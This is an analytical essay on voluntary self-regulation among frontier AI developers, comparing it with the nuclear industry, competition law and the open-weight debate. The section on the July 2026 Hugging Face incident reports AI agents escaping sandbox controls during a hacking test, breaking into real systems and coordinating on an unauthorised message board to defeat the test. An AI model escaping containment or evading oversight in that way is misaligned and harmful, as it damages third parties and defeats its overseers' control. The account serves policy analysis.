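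The public did not see these ratings. INPO at first sent its written reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and noticed that the inspectors were softening their criticism because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might lead to. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later said that discussions had become more candid. An AI programme might also have to keep its reviews secret to keep them frank, and outsiders would then have to take the industry's word that the reviews were working.

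Embarrassment was not always enough. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found managers who would not enforce standards and a parent company, Philadelphia Electric, that would not support changes. A second review a year later again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter and met the chief executive in private, but the next review was still poor. Finally, INPO assembled an industry panel, which criticised senior management so harshly that the company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes.

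In Taylor and Wolak's account, the pressure came from within the industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on the same pages of Rees's book, apparently for the same episode, but reports that INPO brought about the dismissals by passing damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors. Both accounts may be true, because a board is likely to listen more carefully to its peers if the regulator can close the plant.

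Insurance also gave INPO influence over plant owners. The owners set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that belongs to its policyholders. An owner has to join INPO to buy a policy, and poor results in INPO's inspections raise the premium. Ordinary commercial insurance for the plants' liability to third parties had not prevented the accident.

The history also shows that shared liability may achieve little by itself. In 1975, Congress made reactor owners jointly responsible for part of the cost of any major accident, to be paid only after it happened. This gave each owner a financial stake in the others' safety, yet they built no effective system for policing one another until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

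Once they had a system, performance improved on most measures. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Unplanned shutdowns became rarer after the accident, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and there was no other major accident. INPO deserves part of the credit, but Taylor and Wolak list other causes: the federal regulator changed its approach, stronger companies took over weaker companies' plants until ten utilities owned over 70 per cent of capacity, and some states let owners earn more when their plants ran reliably.

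A shared reputation can also lead companies to hide what went wrong. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to expose failings on both sides. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the two companies abruptly settled out of court.

### Why reactors were an easier case

Nobody could run a reactor without a federal licence, so INPO's founders knew exactly which other companies' accidents could hurt them, and a company that resisted had to fear the regulator. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats the regulator's power as essential, and cites the argument that the constant threat of tighter regulation sustains the industry's self-regulation. Frontier AI developers in the United States need no comparable licence.

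The owners also had less to gain from taking risks. Most sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover their costs, so a plant that kept running when it should have shut down earned little extra. Taylor and Wolak worried that newer wholesale markets were changing this. A reactor that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to run might sell its power at $50 or $60 on an ordinary day and at $3,000 during a shortage, when its owner would least want to close it for safety. If that prospect could strain a system as strong as INPO, AI developers are under far more pressure, since they compete for what they believe may be the most valuable market in history.

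The country could get its electricity from coal and gas, so it could do without nuclear power. According to Taylor and Wolak, this made the threat to every plant believable and gave reactor owners a reason to police one another. Substitutes are likely to have the opposite effect on AI developers. Utilities never lost customers to people running free copies of their reactors, but a customer who leaves a careful AI developer can download a free model, and that model may cause the next accident.

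Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, where public anger after the 2008 crisis did limited damage to the industry because people thought the economy could not manage without it. AI developers could end up in either position. Governments may rescue the AI industry after a disaster instead of punishing it if they come to see it as vital to the economy and national security. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that rescue and punishment largely exclude each other. A developer that expects a rescue has less reason to worry about a rival's carelessness.

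The number of developers matters even if all of them mean well. The same article applies an idea known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several developers each decide independently whether a model is safe to release, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. With n developers, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.95^n,

or about 14 per cent for three developers and 40 per cent for ten. The 5 per cent is invented, and real developers' mistakes would not be independent. The leaders' own care can lower their share of the risk, but the reputation they want to protect also depends on entrants whose decisions they do not control. For reactors, the licence kept n small.

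Aviation also gives the optimists qualified support. Passengers fly less after a fatal crash, whichever airline was responsible. Barnett and King recount that after the attacks of September 2001, even minor security breaches made news and led to demands that raised costs for every airline. Simpson and colleagues draw eight lessons for AI, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. They think that in AI too, an industry consortium can use the expertise and resources of the firms, which know the technology best, and can reduce risk without burdening them excessively. They have in mind the Frontier Model Forum and a second consortium, organised around the American government's AI Safety Institute. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, so even these sympathetic writers do not leave the work to industry alone.

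### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 tested whether the leading frontier AI developers believe that one company's safety failure can hurt them all. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of the company's models were taking an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards when they got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

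The research organisation METR investigated independently and found that about 700 AI agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past the test. OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. The damage was small, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

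Anthropic's reaction largely fits the shared-fate argument. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems at three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, published the results a week later and urged other developers to do similar checks.

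Anthropic also distinguished its case from OpenAI's. Claude had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the test set-up and said that its newest model had stopped once it realised the target was real. These differences matter, but a company protecting its reputation has reason to stress them. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Amodei also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's.

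Other companies moved quickly to prevent a political reaction. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, describes an open letter, published three days after OpenAI's disclosure, that urged the American government not to ban open-weight models. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, and Google and OpenAI added their names later, leaving Anthropic as the only one of the Forum's six members that did not sign. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia also formed an alliance to build open-source tools for defence against hacking. The signatories may sincerely believe that open models make everyone safer, but a letter against new restrictions does not make another developer's tests more secure.

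The campaign group Public Citizen concluded that the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one accident. Anthropic's voluntary review was fast and found break-ins that two of the victims had missed, but the company was examining itself. Within a few years of Three Mile Island, reactor owners were letting an organisation of their peers into every plant, whereas neither the letter, the alliance nor Anthropic's review gave any developer the right to inspect another. Three Mile Island had also put every owner's business at risk. An accident that does little harm to other developers is weaker evidence of how far they would go to prevent the next one.

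### What competition law lets rivals agree

Leading developers that want to police one another may not be legally free to do so. Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals that limit competition, because they usually mean higher prices or less choice for customers. Barnett and King explain that this law often stops a trade body from punishing its members, so self-regulation tends to rely on looser pressure. Reactor owners that sold at regulated prices had less competition to restrict.

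The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Customers lose nothing if one developer warns another about a new way of defeating safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's cooperation has mostly been of this sort. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all the Forum's members agreed to share information about flaws in models, attempts to gain unauthorised access to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had spent a year working out the agreement's scope with its members' experts and lawyers. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 says that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks through a system designed to comply with antitrust law. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how the agreement works in practice.

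Agreements between developers become legally riskier the closer they come to commercial decisions. If developers told one another their release dates, they could use the information to avoid competing. A joint promise to delay new models, or to keep them below some level of ability, resembles an agreement to restrict output, which competition authorities treat with particular suspicion. A collective refusal to do business with a developer that ignores the rules would also raise suspicion because it looks like a boycott. Yet these measures would do the most to relieve the pressure of a race. Amodei's plan to slow development includes common limits for companies in democratic countries, but he accepts that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" without government support.

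Amodei proposes legislation. If a law set the pace, companies would not need an agreement with their rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, proposes a less direct route. The government would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual that they owned together. They would elect its board, and the mutual could inspect its members, fund safety research and make cover conditional on good practice. Government approval of the arrangement would shield cooperation on safety from antitrust claims.

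The proposal would give AI developers something like the link between INPO and the reactor owners' insurer. Its author regards the Forum as a possible beginning, with "a very long way to go", and doubts that developers would form such a mutual unprompted. With either remedy, the leading developers would need government help before they could safely bind one another to the most costly rules. Until then, each can set rules for itself and hope the others follow.

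## The case that open-weight developers are not the threat

Supporters of open weights object to the view, common among both pessimists and optimists about voluntary rules, that a company publishing its weights makes the rules harder to keep. They don't see the company as a defector, because a defector breaks rules it could have kept. Many of the incumbents' rules control how customers use a hosted service, and an open-weight developer can't apply them to downloaded copies. Supporters also believe that publication makes AI safer in ways that closed companies can't match, so an open-weight developer benefits the public even if it never joins the programme.

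Ben Brooks defends this view in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce. Brooks concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than its closed equivalent, but sees the developer as only one of many parties that can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, security companies can fix the flaws that hackers exploit, and DNA suppliers can refuse orders.

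### The letter of July 2026

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prompted the industry's open letter. It came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the Trump administration considered responses including purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them.

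On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face were among the first to sign. More than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list.

Much of the letter is about economics. Start-ups and universities can adapt an open model without paying to train one, and customers who run their own copy can't be locked into a single supplier. On safety, the signatories argue that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

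Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position on open-weight AI. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells access to closed models, but Google and OpenAI mostly do too, and they signed.

They may have signed because the letter committed them to little. It opposes government restrictions but doesn't oblige anyone to publish or test a model, so a company could defend others' right to publish and still keep its own best models closed. Brooks had noticed a year earlier that OpenAI approved gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models. Meta, long a champion of open weights, had delayed its largest open model and hinted that it might keep future ones private.

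### Inspection and repair

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which runs much of the internet and which thousands of outsiders have helped to secure. The comparison holds fairly well for inspection. Researchers can test an open model and check its developer's claims about its behaviour without asking permission. Some research on how models reason internally requires the weights. Brooks adds that a business can look for hidden faults in a model before relying on it, then adapt it to a specialised task. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

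Models are harder to repair than software. A programmer can read source code and correct the faulty line, but weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only a little of what they do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also point out that a flaw in a popular open model can persist in every product built on it until that product's makers install a correction. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models, so they are unlikely to be hostile to open weights.

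Their review of safeguards also reports discouraging results for repairs made late in a model's development. Unlearning methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but researchers have defeated leading versions by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never acquired, although the user can still supply it in a prompt. Open-weight developers can therefore take some precautions that survive publication, but they have to take them early.

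### Access for defenders

Both sides cite the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's closed models attacked the company and an open-weight model helped it investigate. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruders. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work, because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Fortune (2026), these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model itself also meant that the company didn't have to send the stolen credentials recorded in the log to an outside provider.

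Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, which announced its alliance for open security tools, cites the episode as a reason for governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own equipment. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

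Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders a model that refuses less. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes. But registered defenders still depend on the developer and its government for access. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the American Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. No government could switch off a model that defenders had already downloaded.

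Attackers can also download GLM-5.2. A month before Hugging Face used the model, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Security experts cited by CyberScoop expect low-level criminals to be among the biggest beneficiaries, since they previously lacked the skill or money for serious attacks. One successful investigation and some forum conversations can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more.

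### Concentrated power

Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", an economy in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent AI from a handful of companies and can neither inspect nor change it. Open models give those customers an alternative, which limits what the leading companies can charge and the terms they can impose. This argument somewhat weakens the optimistic case for a small group of leading developers, because a group small enough to agree easily on safety rules can also agree easily on prices.

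However, the competition that protects customers also makes restraint harder for the members of a voluntary programme. Someone who wants more competitors has to show either that those competitors won't neglect safety to keep up, or that concentrated power is the greater danger. The letter praises competition without weighing it against the risk of a race.

Brooks also doubts that open frontier models will always be available. Training them may become so expensive that only a few rich companies can do it, and those willing to give a model away will probably make their money from something else. They could stop releasing models whenever it no longer suited them. In that case open weights would disperse power less than their supporters hope, because users would depend on a few large firms continuing to release them.

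### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's refusal to sign led to accusations that it wanted to ban its open-weight competitors. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In his view, banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American developers from competition and do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

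Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. Open weights have little effect on that danger, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear is misuse by criminals or terrorists, and he thinks open weights may add to that risk.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, in part, competition, but not with its claim that broad access favours defenders. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials. The defence would take years even in the best case, as it did when the American government rushed to develop covid vaccines, whereas software companies can send out a fix within days. Amodei presents this imbalance as a worry that testing should settle,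 and he offers no measurements of it. If he is right, the Hugging Face case is weak evidence about the most serious misuse, because a lesson from computer security may not apply to disease.

Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before developers release any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He writes that the testing would have to include China to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. He also mentions research, partly Anthropic's own, on training a model in modules. A developer might one day publish such a model without the module that holds the dangerous knowledge, though Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown the method only at small scale.

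The same tests could still lead closed and open-weight developers to different decisions. A closed developer can count its monitoring and its model's refusals as protection, but an open-weight developer has to assume that somebody will remove the refusals, so its testers must find out what the model can do without them. Tse and colleagues accept this and recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

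### Who would gain from the proposed rules

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Economists call the general problem regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defines it as the process by which an industry comes to dominate the regulators or legislators who oversee it, and lists several features that make it more likely. Two of them, rapid innovation and an industry that knows far more than its regulator, are present in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption. Officials may simply hear most often from the companies with the most expertise.

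The charge is more plausible for some rules than for others. Anthropic opposes a ban on Chinese open models, even though a ban would directly help American closed developers. But it supports tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation, both of which would raise its Chinese rivals' costs. Amodei defends these measures on national security grounds, but they would protect Anthropic's lead whatever his reasons.

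Other rules favour closed developers because of their wording. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to include a "full shutdown" capability. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this provoked a debate about open-source development. An open-weight developer can't turn off copies that belong to other people, so a broadly worded shutdown duty could prevent it from publishing a model's weights, even if the rule didn't mention publication. Brooks makes a similar objection to licensing and to liability for what others do with a model. Closed developers can comply with both more easily, and Brooks says that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for licences.

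Testing and paperwork are hardest on small companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that compliance costs can entrench the leaders if only large laboratories can afford them, and proposes scaling duties to capability and giving smaller developers grants and free compliance tools. Amodei would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would require only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

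These exemptions answer the complaint about start-ups, but they do little for companies that want to publish frontier models. Brooks objects that such companies face a "regulatory cliff": an open developer is exempt until its model crosses the threshold, and then faces uncertain liability with no clear way to comply.

Profiting from a rule doesn't prove that a company supports it in bad faith, because a company that sincerely thought open weights were dangerous would also sell closed models. Better evidence is whether the company supports rules that cost it money, and whether the burden of its proposed rules depends on a model's measured danger or only on its country and method of release. Open-weight developers should also have a practical way to comply. Anthropic's proposal for equal tests does reasonably well by these standards, if an open model can actually pass. Its position on chips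 is harder to judge, because it could hold the same position out of either caution or commercial interest.

The letter's signatories deserve the same scrutiny, because opposing a rule can be as self-interested as proposing one. Brooks, who agrees with them about open weights, complains that large technology companies objected when the Biden administration asked for their safety test results and have resisted similar European requirements.

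### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute is about how to measure the danger of an open release. Its marginal risk is the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. If a new model enables nothing that downloadable models don't already, withholding it doesn't make anyone safer.

OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. In July 2025 it delayed the release, then fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it. Gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already open-weight, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not add substantially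 to the danger and released the model in August.

An open-weight model that scores the same as a closed one could still give attackers more help, because the closed model may refuse dangerous questions and its developer can close the account of a user who keeps asking. The comparison with DeepSeek and Moonshot is more convincing because anyone could download their models. By the same logic, the first company to release an open-weight model with a given capability adds the most risk, and those that follow add little.

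Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that the standard keeps changing. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent, every developer could call its own contribution minor, but the total risk would be 63 per cent higher. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each release.

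### Release in tiers

Several writers propose that a model's tested risk should determine how widely its developer shares it. In the scheme from Özcan and colleagues, most models could remain open to everyone. A more dangerous model with clear scientific value would go only to verified researchers, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank admit only approved users. Other users could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release. A single public leak of a restricted model's weights would end the restriction.

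Tse and colleagues divide models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or to selected users, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. The boundaries depend on the model's abilities, who could misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm, so better defences could make a model acceptable that was once too dangerous.

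GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used, went through such a sequence in August 2026. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. On 14 August the company said it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company then offered wider access through its own service. It released the weights last, three days early, and users had downloaded the main version 94,403 times by 2 September, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

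Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. An open-weight entrant had taken a precaution similar to the incumbents', which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such companies simply ignore the rules. The delay also gave defenders a head start on attackers.

It was a modest precaution, though. Two weeks is little time to fix thousands of flaws and get users to install the fixes, and after publication anyone could try to remove the safeguards. Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests it already expected to publish. Tse and colleagues present the case as a good example of staged release, but three of them work for Z.ai. A harder test of the tiers would be a model that an open-weight developer finished and then decided not to publish.

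### Who may decide

Brooks and Amodei are closer on testing than the argument over the letter suggests. If necessary, Brooks would require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and record the reasons for their decision. Developers would still decide whether to release, and the government would need strong evidence of harm to intervene. Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers, who they say should publish only with credible evidence that the risks are under control. Amodei wants compulsory tests to settle whether open models are more dangerous, but he doesn't explain in his reply who would set the passing mark.

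The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it usually is for a new capability. Brooks's rule would let a developer publish a model whose danger was plausible but unproven, and if the danger turned out to be real, nobody could recall the model. Özcan and colleagues' rule might keep a harmless model from researchers and small businesses for years, because a developer can rarely prove that nobody will find a harmful use.

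American policy had not settled the question by November 2026, when officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to state on its website that its customer service agent runs on Qwen. Such a rule would cover a harmless Chinese model but not a dangerous American one. A rule based on test results would avoid that problem, but governments would still have to agree on what to do when American and Chinese evaluators disagreed about a model.

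## Whether developers are alike enough to share rules

A voluntary rule has to suit each developer that adopts it, whereas governments could impose a test on every developer within their reach. Suiting them all is easier when the rule burdens them about equally. Frontier developers train their models by broadly similar methods, so a new test for dangerous abilities burdens most of them to a similar degree. They differ much more in what they sell, whether they publish their models' weights, which government they answer to and who could sue them.

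A rule against publishing dangerous weights shows why this matters. In the invented numbers used earlier, a developer that holds back loses 10 and gives every developer, itself included, 3. If four open-weight developers all kept the rule, each would lose 10 and gain 12, so they might well agree to it. Now suppose that two of the four are closed. They were never going to publish their weights, so they lose nothing by complying, and their compliance adds no benefit. The two open-weight developers still lose 10 each, and their restraint gives each of the four developers 6. The group as a whole gains 24 and loses 20, but each open-weight developer ends up 4 worse off and will refuse unless somebody compensates it.

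### What developers sell

| Developer | Home | Main source of money | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Subscriptions and usage fees | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | Subscriptions and usage fees | Best models closed, some weaker ones open |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, with an American parent | Google's advertising and cloud business | Best models closed, smaller ones open |
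| Meta | United States | Advertising | Long open, now moving towards closed |
| xAI | United States | Subscriptions, usage fees and Elon Musk's other businesses | Current models closed, some older ones open |
| Mistral | France | Contracts with businesses and governments | Some open, some closed |
| Cohere | Canada | Contracts with businesses and governments | Some published for non-commercial use |
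| DeepSeek | China | Usage fees; a hedge fund paid for its early work | Open |

If Anthropic published its best model, it would be giving away its product. Meta sells advertising, so it loses few sales by giving a model away, and the free model may hurt competitors that charge for theirs. Selling advertising also gives Meta less reason to value the reputation a safety programme brings. A bank that wants an AI model for its staff may ask how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, but a company buying ads on Instagram probably won't.

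Mistral and Cohere have many customers who want to run models on their own machines. These customers need a copy of the weights, even if the developer never publishes them, so the incumbents' practice of monitoring a hosted service for misuse works poorly for both companies.

DeepSeek describes itself as a "research team" with an "open-source approach". It charges for its hosted service, but any company can download the same weights and offer a rival service. Openness also gives it access to customers who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out, foreign companies can run the weights on their own infrastructure and keep sensitive data off outside servers. DeepSeek would lose some of those customers if it closed its models, whereas Anthropic's customers are already used to a closed service.

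These positions can change. Baidu, the Chinese search company, used to keep its models closed but has since published the weights of some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Meta has been moving the other way, from open to closed. A company may accept a rule on publication when the rule doesn't restrict its plans, then find it burdensome after changing strategy. Developers that look alike when they sign may therefore not stay alike.

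### Who could be sued

A company that hosts a model can keep records of what its users asked. If someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can demand those records and try to show that the model contributed. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, any records are on the user's machine, and somebody may have retrained the model since its release. An open-weight developer is therefore harder to hold responsible, even if its model caused the same harm.

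DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which disclaims the supplier's liability for what happens when people use its software. That protects DeepSeek against people who accept the licence. If one of them used the model to harm someone else, the victim would not have accepted the licence and could still try to sue. But the victim would have to trace the harm to DeepSeek and, if the company had few assets in the victim's country, might have to pursue the money in China.

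Larger companies also have more to lose from a serious accident. Google and Meta could pay enormous damages, but a start-up can lose only what it owns. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt the start-up, a bigger one costs its owners nothing extra. Other things being equal, rules that reduce the risk of a catastrophe are therefore worth more to a rich company. The optimists' argument that developers fear one another's disasters applies best to the largest incumbents.

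### Twelve frameworks side by side

The companies' written policies offer a more direct comparison. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The researchers scored each framework on every criterion, giving quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, then weighted the scores to get a percentage.

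Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so companies could do much better than the current leader without inventing new practices.

Even the best framework has large gaps. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

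Cohere's framework, last in the ranking, focuses on harms that might affect its business customers, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination, and has no thresholds for catastrophic abilities. It reflects Cohere's business more than it resembles the other frameworks. A company that sells tools for office work may see little reason to pay for tests of whether its models can help with a biological weapon, at least until they become capable enough to do so.

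The frameworks are most alike in the areas where all of them are weak. On risk analysis, the median score was 17 per cent and the best practice reached only 28. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for this may not exist yet. On governance, the median was only 20 per cent, although the best practice reached 75 and companies could borrow most of what they need from older industries. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. An auditor costs roughly the same whether a developer is open or closed, so differences between business models don't explain why so many companies lack one.

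Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies reserve the right to decide later, saying they "may consider" pausing development or will act "as appropriate". It is often unclear who has the final say. Several measure risk against what their competitors have released. Some had already weakened commitments in later versions of their frameworks without explaining why. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, which gives companies another reason to keep their promises vague.

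The scores measure what companies wrote, which may not match how careful they are in practice. Scoring also requires judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier paper by one of the same authors, Siméon Campos. The sample of twelve companies leaves out Mistral and all Chinese developers, which are among those whose participation matters most to this question.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published its own policy, the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, in the transparency section of its website on 3 December 2026. It covers the whole life of a model, from training to after release. Zhao (赵, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, that the document is the public summary of an internal framework.

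Under the policy, DeepSeek must approve a model separately for its hosted service, which includes its website and API, and for publication as downloadable weights. A model can be approved for the hosted service but rejected for publication. Liu (刘, 2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the filters on DeepSeek's servers aren't included with the weights.

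For either channel, DeepSeek's staff assess the model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as large-scale deception) and loss of control. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself, resisting changes to its goals or seeking power. In each area, the staff have to find out what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Checking tendencies as well as abilities is sensible, because a model that can deceive people but rarely tries to is less worrying than one that tries often.

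If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it must also repeat the tests with the service's safeguards turned off.

DeepSeek then puts the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with two groups of other companies' models, the strongest that anyone can download and the leading ones that users can reach only through a controlled service. It compares them separately in each risk area because a model with mediocre overall scores might still be unusually good at hacking.

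A tier L1 model is weaker in that area than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek can publish it once it passes the ordinary assessment.

A model in L2 equals or beats the best open-weight model but falls short of the closed frontier. For such a model, DeepSeek must carry out a "red-line analysis" of how close the remaining risk comes to a level the company regards as intolerable. It must then apply the policy's safeguards strictly, favoring those that keep working after release. It must also complete the tests without service-level safeguards, consider releasing the model in stages, and get explicit approval from an internal ethics committee. Cheng (程, 2026) sets out these conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi.

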